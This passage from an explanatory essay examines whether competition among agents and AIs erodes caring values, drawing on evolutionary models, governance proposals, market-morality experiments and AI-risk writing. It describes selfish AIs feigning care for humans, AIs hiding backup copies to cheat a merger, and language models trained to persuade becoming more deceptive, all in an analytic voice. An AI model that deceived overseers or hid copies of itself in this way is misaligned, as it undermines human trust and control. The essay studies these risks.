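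Limited computation could give general preferences an advantage. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, models agents that do worse the more complicated their strategies are. In a single game, selection favours a simple fixed action, such as always refusing to help. But agents that face many different games would need a separate rule for each. If each extra rule carries a large enough penalty, a single preference that takes others' welfare into account can be stable. This supports Millidge's last condition but also shows how it could fail. As computation becomes easier, agents can make more exceptions to the preference, and may do so where the other side is too weak to object.

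Other commenters argued that even sincere cooperation among AIs need not include humans. One gave the example of corporations, which build reputations, keep agreements and form alliances. This is useful to people, but a world of only corporations would be dead. Another pointed to how humans treat other species. A third thought that people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them makes them exploitable. The habit works well as long as everyone has it, but it could be ruinous once there are selfish AIs that can copy themselves quickly.

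In reply to another critic, Millidge accepted much of this. He said that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs might not involve humans or lead to the values people think of as good. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt that competition must destroy every cooperative value, but little reason to expect the surviving values to protect anyone outside the coalition.

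### Would readable minds reward caring or reliability?

If AIs can read each other's minds, a caring AI can prove that it cares, but its partners may not need that proof. A selfish AI could show them a part of its program that makes it keep any agreement it signs, and let them confirm that it can't change that part. For a simple trade, this works as well as caring. Good monitoring of what agents do has the same effect, as with the embezzlers. Millidge expects that if monitoring became perfect, many human values would lose their purpose, though he thinks this might be a good thing.

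An agent that really cares about its partner is more useful to that partner when their agreement can't cover everything that might happen. Suppose an AI leaves another in charge of a distant star system for a thousand years. No contract could list every emergency, and an agent that only obeys the listed rules may find a gap it can exploit. An agent that wants its partner to do well has no reason to look for one. Agents that can read each other's minds might therefore offer better terms to partners that care, especially for long and unpredictable projects.

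However, they would pay for an agent that cares about them. Concern for a weaker population could even put them off, since an ally might leave a battle to defend people who contribute nothing to it. In Alger and Weibull's terms, the protector helps a population that can't pass the benefit back to other protectors, so only the protector's loss affects selection, however large the benefit is.

People sometimes treat kindness to the weak as a sign of good character, such as when they judge a possible business partner by how he treats waiters. But as with the displays that Bostrom discusses, nobody needs the sign if they can check the character directly. Better mind-reading among AIs might therefore help them trust each other but remove one of the rewards for treating humans well.

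Humans would also be worse than AIs at judging whether an AI really cares. AIs may understand each other's minds long before humans understand AI minds, so humans would have to rely on outward behaviour, and a selfish AI can act as if it cares for as long as that benefits it. An AI would then benefit from really caring about other AIs, but with humans it would benefit only from seeming to care.

Caring about the powerless could still attract powerful partners who fear that they may become powerless themselves. Alger and Weibull's model can cover meetings between rich and poor agents, provided that no agent knows in advance whether it will be rich or poor. A strong AI that might be weak in a century has reason to prefer allies who don't abandon the weak, much as healthy people buy insurance against illness. It could judge potential allies by how they treat humans now, or by reading their intentions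 toward allies who are no longer useful.

This insurance may take very few resources. If keeping humans alive uses a billionth of an AI's resources, and the trust this earns increases those resources by a millionth, the AI gains a thousand times what it gives up. But the benefit disappears once the strongest AIs are sure that they will never be weak. AIs must also see how an ally treats humans as evidence of how it treats the weak in general. They might instead see humans as a separate case, just as most people eat meat but remain loyal to their friends.

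## Can agents that care agree to limit the competition?

If the protector and the reinvestor in the opening example both had to spend a fifth of their income on the weaker population, both would grow at 8 percent a year and the protector would keep half of everything. The reinvestor has no reason to accept such a rule. But if many agents care about something besides growth, they might agree to limit the competition among themselves and impose the limits on everyone else.

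In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the alternative an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether they wanted this.

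According to Assadi, preventing an evolutionary future requires a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Leaving extinction aside, the chance of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the chance that none of these appears. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the others fail, would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more. To get below 1 percent, they would have to give each a chance of nearly 80 percent.

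### One authority at the top

Bostrom first considers preventing fitness maximizers from ever arising, and concludes that this can't be the main defence. Even if agents copy themselves perfectly, one of them may become a fitness maximizer as it learns, gains new abilities or combines its modules with another agent's. Ruling this out might require a static society that bans experimentation. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily make as many copies of themselves as they could.

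He prefers to change which agents multiply fastest. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental work, but it would lose the extra output that outsourcing brings. Taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would instead limit outsourcing to the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a tax transfers a tenth of the reinvestor's income to the protector, which still spends 2 units a year for every 100 it owns. As long as the two are equally rich, both grow at 9 percent a year.

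A country with rivals can't sustain this tax. Suppose a neighbour starts out equally rich but contains only reinvestors. It grows at 10 percent a year, and after a century the country with the tax has about 40 percent of the neighbour's wealth. Selection now acts on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no neighbours, could control evolution in the long run.

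A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. It could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its constitution. The permanent alliance that Bostrom thinks might win a war over resources would also be a kind of singleton, though it would come to power only after a lot of destruction.

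Assadi describes two ways to get a world government. National elites might gradually hand over power to international bodies, which today can withhold aid or access to markets but can't use force. Or one country might pull far ahead and conquer the rest. Britain went from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent during the Industrial Revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15 percent to perhaps 95. If that country only matched Britain's growth relative to everyone else, it would reach about 76 percent, but that might be enough to conquer the rest.

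The government would then have to last. Even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. The government would also have to control colonists many light-years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws. One of those laws would require any successors to share that desire, and the checks on successors would become stricter as technology improved.

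If each generation had a 1 percent chance of producing rebels that nobody could stop, the singleton would have a better than even chance of falling within 69 generations. As with a single agent that wants to preserve its values, the risk shrinks only if the checks improve faster than the minds being checked.

### Why bargains fail

People sometimes limit competition without any authority above them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, restricted the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved by one spot a day, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. Assadi takes the example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. But an AI that secretly builds faster successors may be harder to detect than a boat in the wrong place.

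Independent powers can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If both know that the first state has a 60 percent chance of winning, it expects to gain 50 from a war and its rival expects 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if each thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 65, and no division can give both states that much.

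The agents could settle the question by revealing their strength, but this might weaken them. For example, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, it would probably help an enemy plan one. Assadi hopes that cryptography may help, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Two states that agree about the odds still have to trust each other. If the first state gets 60 percent of the territory without a fight, it may use its new strength to demand the rest. To prevent this, each side could deposit money that it loses if it breaks the treaty, as Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for climate agreements. The two sides could also build "treaty bots" together, robots that enforce the treaty on their own. But the deposits are safe only if whoever holds them is trustworthy, and both sides must be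 sure that the robots contain no hidden tricks.

Assadi illustrates the danger of hidden tricks with a 2015 programming contest. Contestants wrote nuclear inspection software, which compares an object with a known sample and outputs only whether the object is a warhead. The code had to look harmless to experts but secretly accept fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with hardly any fissile material could pass. A state could use such a program to claim credit for dismantling warheads while keeping the real ones. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would rule out some tricks, but the two sides might still misunderstand what they had specified.

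Greater wealth could make bargaining easier. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so they have less reason to risk what they own by fighting for more. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that wants as much as possible of some good thing, because it values each additional galaxy as much as the one before.

### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs that want to cooperate with companies that want to do the same. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the company works for its owners. Dai thought that merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to act for both. His later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes this as combining their utility functions.

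If the protector and a paperclip maker merged by simply adding their aims together, their joint successor might spend everything on whichever aim scored higher per unit of resources. They could avoid this by giving the successor a fixed budget for each aim. They could then build it at a site both can watch, and transfer their resources to it 1 percent at a time so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step. Once both originals had shut down, selection could no longer favour one over the other. But either might have hidden a backup copy of itself, which human business partners can't do.

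*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and that they may learn no more from reading each other's code than people would from each other's brain scans. Assadi has similar doubts about neural networks, but says AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others can trust them. In that case, mergers may become possible only after many generations of competition.

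### Policing those who won't agree

Power maximizers have no reason to sign a treaty against waste, because they want the race itself. Agents with other values would have to stop them by force. Carlsmith suggests banning the creation of power maximizers, or limiting how fast anyone may settle space, reproduce, develop technology or build weapons.

A ban on power maximizers requires enforcers who can recognise them. Watching behaviour isn't enough, because a patient agent that reinvests everything acts just like a power maximizer until it starts to spend. The enforcers would have to examine agents' motives directly, or limit everyone's growth, which would slow down the patient agents too. It is also unclear which agents the ban should cover, since many may want power partly for its own sake.

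The police would also have to overcome free-riding. If nine allies out of ten can stop a dangerous rival, the tenth can stay out of the fight, keep growing and be just as safe. Tolerating this would reward the members that contribute least, so the alliance has to make taking part a condition of membership.

### How long is there to agree?

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (Raemon, October 2025) argues that an agreement has to come while agents that care are still dominant. Raemon assumes a lot of good luck, in that the first powerful AIs are fairly kind, defensive systems catch any AI that tries to race ahead of the others, and the AIs agree to leave Earth alone. Raemon also assumes that nobody learns how to make much stronger AIs reliably safe and that no single power is in charge. Even with that luck, Raemon expects most biological humans to die or die out some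 10 to 80 years later, though with a great deal of uncertainty.

The early kindness fades because digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and a single lineage that grabs all it can is enough to start the process. The others may feel little pressure until the solar system's unclaimed matter runs out. Raemon agrees that superintelligent AIs could probably see this coming and set up a permanent safeguard. But digital minds think so fast that if these AIs delay even a year, many of the allies they need may have stopped caring about anything subtle.

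The growth model gives a rough idea of how long they might have. Let s₀ be the share of resources that power maximizers start with, s₁ the share at which it becomes too late to stop them, and g their growth advantage over everyone else per generation. The number of generations left is:

n = (1/g) · ln{[s₁/(1 − s₁)] / [s₀/(1 − s₀)]}

Suppose power maximizers start with 0.1 percent, and the others can stop them only while the maximizers own less than 30 percent. The 30 percent is purely an assumption, and the true figure would depend on weapons, distances and how well the others work together. With an advantage of 5 percent per generation for the maximizers, the others have about 121 generations to stop them, and with an advantage of 50 percent they have about 12.

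| Power maximizers start with | Too late to stop them at (assumed) | Generations left at a 5% advantage | Generations left at a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 94 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 121 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 138 | 14 |
| One billionth | 30% | 398 | 40 |

These figures treat growth as continuous. If the advantage compounds once per generation, the second row becomes 124 and 15. If a generation takes 20 years of subjective time and digital minds run a thousand times faster than people, each generation lasts about a week. The 121 generations would take just under two and a half years, and the 12 would take about three months.

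For most of that time, the danger would look small. Halfway to the deadline, power maximizers would own only 2 percent of everything. If the others waited until that share reached 10 percent, the slower rate would leave them 27 generations to agree and act, and the faster rate would leave them fewer than three.

Some agents that care might not help stop the power maximizers. If all other owners join the coalition, stopping power maximizers that own 30 percent of resources means outweighing them by seven to three. If the owners of only a fifth of the remaining resources join, the coalition's advantage falls to that ratio when power maximizers own about 8 percent, after 89 generations instead of 121.

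The deadline is later if most agents that care are patient. A patient agent that reinvests everything falls behind only because of handicaps such as protecting fragile beings or checking its successors. If these reduce its standing by 0.1 percent per generation, the deadline is about 6,000 generations away. Raemon's argument is therefore most worrying for early AIs that are kind but plan badly, or that don't care what their successors value.

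### Replies to the deadline

One commenter on Raemon's essay pointed out that agents who can defend their own region against any attack would lose only the rest of the universe if they lost the race. But the commenter didn't see how such a defence could exist. Assadi gives a historical example of safety through distance. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may have faced no competition from farmers for a long time, until ships were good enough to reach them.

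Another commenter thought that AIs might turn out to share people's aims even if nobody ever had good reason to be confident that they would. Raemon was not arguing against this. If it came true, the AIs would want a safeguard too and could start on it early, which would make the deadline easier to meet.

A third commenter agreed that the future could easily go wrong, but doubted that anyone could design a safeguard today. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, and any detailed plan for a permanently good industrial future would have failed or made things worse. The commenter also feared that the people most likely to gain central power today would be cruel. Raemon replied that we can still work out roughly what a solution has to do. The steam engine example is a good argument against building a singleton now, but it doesn't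 give us more time, and waiting to learn more is wise only if we can still act afterwards.

Raemon also suggested sending uploaded humans to every star at once, perhaps ten years ahead of the power maximizers. This plan needs no central power, but Raemon was not satisfied with it because the settlers might face terrible wars and some might create simulated minds that suffer horribly. A ten-year lead would also be of little use unless the settlers could defend the stars they reached.

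### Sharing the universe

Members of a coalition can want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a majority that wants an ordinary kind of utopia and a small group that wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also get what they want from the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise.

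Groups that want similar things may have less to offer each other. Two groups that each want everyone to worship their own god can't both succeed, but either might make a deal with environmentalists. Groups also find it hard to gain from trade if each wants as much as possible of some very specific thing, because every galaxy one uses is lost to the others.

Threats could undo these gains. If one agent hates cruelty to animals, another can extort resources from it by threatening to torture animals. Suppose agents spend 99 percent of all resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out threats. This world is worse than an empty one to someone who thinks a unit of resources spent on harm matters 100 times as much as a unit spent on good. An agreement would have to prevent threats as well as power maximizers. It would also have to stop a majority from banning things that only a minority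 values.

*Convergence and Compromise* warns that trade can achieve little if only a few people hold power, because it is less likely that any of them will have good values to trade for. A dictator could end the competition and the waste it causes, but still leave out most of what makes a future worth having.

### What success might cost

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson sees no way to escape selection except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he thinks this would not be worth it. It would require a strong government over the whole civilization. If that government prevented change while the rest of the universe changed, the civilization might slowly decay, keeping its old values as its influence declined. Organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competitors to replace it if it decayed too.

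A singleton may not need to prevent all change. Bostrom expects that it could allow experiments because it could intervene later if one turned dangerous. A commenter on Raemon's essay suggested that people could change as they liked in digital worlds while the physical world changed slowly. They could test a proposed change in simulation for a very long time before making it real. This would avoid much of the stagnation, though the authority in charge of the physical world would still need a way to correct its own mistakes.

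Hanson adds that stopping evolution would work only until the civilization met aliens who had not stopped. A singleton could prepare for them by reinvesting most of its income, but it would then have to postpone much of what it was meant to protect. Carlsmith agrees that a restrained civilization would probably lose to fully developed power maximizers from elsewhere. He doubts we will meet any, because he thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare.

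Tyranny is a more immediate danger. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. There would be no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It could also forbid all change, which is an easier rule to follow than one that forbids only the changes that threaten the regime.

Carlsmith compares the suppression of new kinds of agents to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. A government that destroys anything likely to outgrow it may destroy better successors along with worse ones. Carlsmith also warns against judging central control by its best version, because the people who try to create it may end up with an incompetent or oppressive version.

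### What would a world of power maximizers contain?

These drawbacks might still be worth accepting if unrestrained competition would leave the universe empty of experience, as in Bostrom's scenario of minds that outsource their own functions. Raemon expects selection to preserve strategic thought, since competitors need it, but sees no strong reason to believe that the best way to think strategically involves feeling anything. A calculator multiplies without the experience a person has when multiplying. Even if some central part of a mind had to be conscious, it might delegate most of its work to unconscious programs.

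Carlsmith is less sure that the result would be empty. Successful power maximizers would be highly intelligent, and if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts, their world would be full of conscious minds. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with competitors constantly trying new strategies. They would have reasons to cooperate, though not with the weak, and would still fight wars. Carlsmith compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying.

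Competitors would also produce some good things as means to other ends, because nearly any ambitious plan involves gaining knowledge and building impressive machines. But someone who reads to get ahead will own fewer books than someone who loves books for their own sake. *Convergence and Compromise* uses this comparison to argue that goods produced only as means are unlikely to add up to a future close to the best possible. The uncertainty is greater for consciousness, because nobody knows how useful it is to a competitor.

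How much risk of tyranny to accept for the sake of an agreement depends on guesses about how good or bad tyranny and unrestrained competition would be. Suppose a well-run agreement is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and any attempt at an agreement ends either well or in tyranny. If unrestrained competition is worth 0.1 and tyranny is worth 0, the attempt is worth making as long as the chance of tyranny is below 90 percent. If unrestrained competition is worth 0.5 and tyranny is worth -1, the attempt is worth making only if that chance is below 25 percent.

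Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial restraints on at least power maximizers, despite the dangers. An agreement that banned only power maximizers and threats would give a would-be tyrant less power to abuse than a government that managed everything. But even this narrow ban might require someone to inspect every mind capable of building a successor, and whoever had that power could use it for much more than enforcing the ban.

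## What happens when people, firms and AI systems compete?

Suppose ten firms make shirts, and five of them pay their workers more than they have to. Competition gets fiercer, and a year later only two still do. The other three owners may hate paying low wages but feel they have no choice, they may have come to think low wages are fair, or they may have gone bankrupt and sold their factories to rivals who never cared. If the competition then eased, owners who had given in to pressure would raise wages again. Owners who had changed their minds would not, and neither would the rivals who had bought the factories.

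Only the bankruptcies are selection in the full sense, because they change the mix of owners through differences in growth and survival. In the Price equation, they appear in the covariance between caring and growth, while changes of mind appear in the term for imperfect inheritance. Giving in to pressure doesn't appear in the equation if the trait is defined as what owners want rather than what they do. Most experiments on competition measure what people do over an hour or two, so they are most informative about pressure.

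### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would have died anyway, but the researchers bought and looked after every mouse a participant saved. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in poison gas. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took €10 and let the mouse die.

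Other participants decided in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 percent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. In a larger market, nine sellers competed for seven buyers. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 76 percent were willing to trade, and the average price fell to €5.10.

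The falling price is weaker evidence of moral decline than it seems, because competition can lower the price even if nobody's morals change. At least two of the nine sellers had to go without a trade, so anyone willing to take €5 could undercut those who wanted €10.

*Markets Tempt* quotes the paper's finding that 22 percent of traders in the two-person market and 24 percent in the larger one never traded. Among people who decided alone from a list of prices, 27 percent refused even €50. Selection could act on such differences between people if refusing made them poorer and they passed on their scruples, but nobody in the experiment could go out of business.

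### Ten chances to give in

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that Falk and Szech had changed two things at once. People who decided alone chose only once, while those in the market bargained ten times. With 604 participants, they tested both individual and market decisions, each made either once or ten times. They also replaced the mouse with a patient in India who had leprosy. If participants took up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, the researchers would not donate 60 francs towards an operation. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

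The table shows how many people were willing to accept 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference in a single round, and its effect over ten rounds was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference with or without a market.

Part of that difference arises because the ten-round figures count anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once. Someone with a 10 percent chance of giving in during any one round has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice, about 57 percent of people in each of the two ten-round groups still accepted.

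About 40 percent of those who decided alone ten times named the same price in every round, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. Among the others, whose price varied, 42 percent would take 10 francs or less in their most generous round, and almost 90 percent would in their least generous. Bartling and his colleagues suggest that doing the right thing in one round may feel like permission to take the money in another. Each round also had only a one in ten chance of counting, which may have made a single lapse feel less serious.

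People did not become more willing to take the money from one round to the next, so the experiment gives no sign that bargaining gradually changed what they valued. Bartling and his colleagues conclude that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's show that markets erode morals, though they don't claim that this never happens.

### One question, 45 experiments

The choice of experiment can matter as much as the competition. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams around the world to design an online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival, so lying paid better. In another, some participants competed for a £10 prize in a task that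 involved positioning sliders on a screen, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the groups without competition would behave better than a random person from the competing groups about 52% of the time.

Results varied widely across the designs, with four showing strong evidence of harm and one showing strong evidence of benefit. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. They found no convincing evidence of harm among the half of the designs that other teams had rated best. A single experiment, whether with mice or leprosy patients, therefore can't settle the question.

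Competing with strangers online for small prizes is also much milder than competing to stay in business. Nobody in these experiments could lose their place to someone less scrupulous. Outside the experiments, competition could replace scrupulous people with less scrupulous ones even if it never changed how anyone behaved.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

In most of these markets each person can make only one trade at a time, so a seller who refuses to trade prevents some harm. But real sellers can often take over a rival's customers. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) tested what difference this makes.

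Five buyers and five sellers traded units of an imaginary good, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The first trades gave the buyer and seller several euros to share, but the last gave them only €0.20. Each person could trade one unit in one version and three in another. In a third version, any one trader could supply or buy everything.

In the unrestricted market, the least scrupulous traders could make all the trades that others refused. Ziegler and her co-authors would expect this to push the market toward its least moral members. Traders could also tell themselves that abstaining was pointless because someone else would make the trade.

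Trade in the unrestricted market reached the level expected of people who didn't care about the vaccines at all. There, 83 percent of participants tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 16 percent when each could trade one unit and 32 percent when each could trade three. So the result did not come from a few unscrupulous people making all the trades.

To check this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who had all shown moderate concern for the donations when deciding alone, and told the members this. These groups traded just as much. In another test, traders who learned that many people had been active in an earlier session became more active themselves. So the main cause was the belief that others would trade anyway.

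Participants still disapproved of trading. They rated it as slightly less inappropriate in a market than when deciding alone, but about equally inappropriate in all three markets. In the unrestricted market, most people who cared kept their values but stopped acting on them, which made it look from outside as if they had disappeared.

A trader who cares about vaccines and is certain that someone else would otherwise make the trade could make it and donate the profit. This would do more good than abstaining, and is a small example of strategy-stealing. But if all ten traders reason this way, the last trade costs UNICEF €1.50 and gives it back at most €0.20. Copying competitors is better than losing to them but much worse than agreeing with them to stop, as it is for the settlers who burn galaxies because their rivals would.

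### Markets and fairness toward strangers

Over centuries, trade may have made people fairer. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) reports on three games played by 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. In the simplest game, one person received a day's local wage and decided how much to give an anonymous partner, who had no say. Giving in this game is close to caring in the sense used here, since the partner can offer nothing in return.

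Average gifts across the 15 populations ranged from 26 to 47 percent. Henrich and his colleagues measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of calories its people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. Communities that bought all their food gave about 17 percentage points more than those that bought none, after adjusting for age, income, education and other differences. Involvement in markets accounted for about half of the variation in average gifts between populations. There were exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who buy almost none of their food but make fairly generous offers.

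The comparison can't show that markets caused the fairness, because people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for stronger evidence in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He counted the ideas related to trade and money in each society's stories, along with ideas such as justice, tolerance, family and obedience.

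Societies whose stories mentioned markets more often also put more weight on values that apply to everyone, relative to loyalty to one's own group. This was true even when comparing neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Education, another possible explanation, was associated with weaker universal values. Enke also used old trade routes and local ecological diversity, which may have encouraged trade without directly affecting morals, and found tentative evidence that markets are partly responsible for the difference in values.

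The link between markets and universal values is modest. After accounting for continent and the number of stories, Enke finds that markets explain about 5 percent of the remaining variation in these values. Counting words also ignores how they are used, so a story that mocks generosity might count the same as one that praises it. In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke adds that societies with looser kinship networks also tend to extend fairness to strangers, so markets are at most one cause among several.

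These findings and the laboratory results may both be right. Someone who has grown up in a trading society may treat strangers more fairly than a forager would, and still take €10 to let a mouse die. Henrich and colleagues suggest that societies with norms that made it safe to deal with strangers prospered, and that their norms spread by conquest and imitation. This would be competition between groups, and the findings don't show that caring individuals outcompeted selfish ones. Competition between groups requires many groups that can succeed or fail separately, which a world of a few powerful AIs might not have.

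People in the study's larger communities were also much more willing to pay to punish unfair behaviour. Henrich and his colleagues think small communities can rely on reputation, which works less well when people don't know one another. Fairness in large societies may therefore depend partly on members who will enforce it even when they lose by doing so.

### A company drops its promise to pause

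The same pressures affect firms that build AI. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, external reviews and recommendations for the whole industry.

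Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

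Futurism, an online magazine, wrote that Anthropic had dropped its core safety commitment and might be following the same path as its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected some readers to be upset by the retreat from binding promises. It said that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But developers face the most pressure to skip safety work when rivals are racing ahead, so a promise with that exception gives the least protection when people most need it.

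Anthropic's argument has the same form as the traders' excuse that someone else will step in, but that doesn't make it false. The traders were interchangeable by design, whereas a leading AI developer may not be. If its best model is six months ahead of everyone else's, a pause could delay progress in the most advanced AI by up to six months. If several rivals have equally good models, they would carry on at much the same pace.

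A developer that pauses can also lose later influence, as an AI would if it stopped its industry while people moved into shelters. If rivals double in size every year, a developer that stops growing for six months falls to about 71 percent of its original size relative to them, and further if customers leave during the pause and don't return.

No rival replaced Anthropic, so its decision to give up its promise to pause is not an example of selection. It looks more like a response to competitive pressure, though the company's priorities may also have changed. If competitors or lawmakers later proposed binding every developer to the same pause, Anthropic's response could help show which explanation is right. A company that gave up its promise only because of competition should be willing to accept the pause again.

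### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and firms serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems can do more of this work at lower cost, institutions that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't, and people will lose much of their leverage over institutions. This can happen without any AI seeking power or any single decision being disastrous.

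Suppose one country reserves half its jobs for humans and its neighbour does not. The neighbour produces more and can afford a larger army. The first country's leaders may care about their citizens and still decide that they must automate to keep up. Once they do, the government no longer depends on taxing citizens' wages, and future leaders can more easily ignore the citizens.

Many institutions may be like the firm that keeps a river clean only to keep its customers. If so, we can infer little from their good record about how they would act without such an incentive. People might still keep control through ownership and the vote, much as the parent controls the security guard, but they would have to hold on to those rights while others needed their cooperation less and less.

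### Are developers breeding tame machines?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks predicts that competition will favour AIs with traits that people don't want. He argues that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic toward others, and that the same could be true of AIs and humans.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) develops this argument with an unusually broad definition of "selfish". An AI counts as selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at people's expense, whatever its goals. One example is an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder to understand. Customers might buy such an AI for good reasons and give up some control without noticing. Because the definition is so broad, the spread of "selfish" AIs wouldn't show that AIs had stopped caring about people.

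The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply by comparing the market for AI to farmers breeding tame animals. Even a ruthless market might favour obedient, harmless AIs, since few customers want a dangerous product. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could become a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

The two sides therefore disagree about how long people will be the ones choosing. They also disagree about how well people can choose when they see only outward behaviour, as Müller and colleagues objected. Experiments with language models can test how well people choose.

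### Models that learn to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences when selling products, campaigning for votes or writing social media posts. The models became more successful but also behaved worse.

| Contest | Improvement | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
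| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative changes. For example, if one post in a hundred had contained disinformation before, almost three in a hundred would afterwards. The harmful behaviour appeared even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

In this experiment the audience acted as the breeder, and rewarding whatever persuaded it also produced deception. This supports the worry that breeders can get traits they never asked for. It doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, because a developer could also test for lies and train the model to avoid them. Real customers may also stop buying from a seller who has cheated them, which a simulated audience that forgets each encounter can't do.

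The experiment comes closest to showing a change in an agent's dispositions. No honest model went out of business. Instead, training changed how each model tended to behave, and the model did not choose the result.

### Generations of donors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let some agents replace others. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, donors decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. A donor who gave 5 units in the first round would have 5 left, while the partner would have 20. Donors could see information about their partner's past behaviour.

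After each game, the top-scoring half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and learned from strategies passed on by earlier generations. Selection could operate because strategies differed between agents and affected survival, and newcomers inherited some of them.

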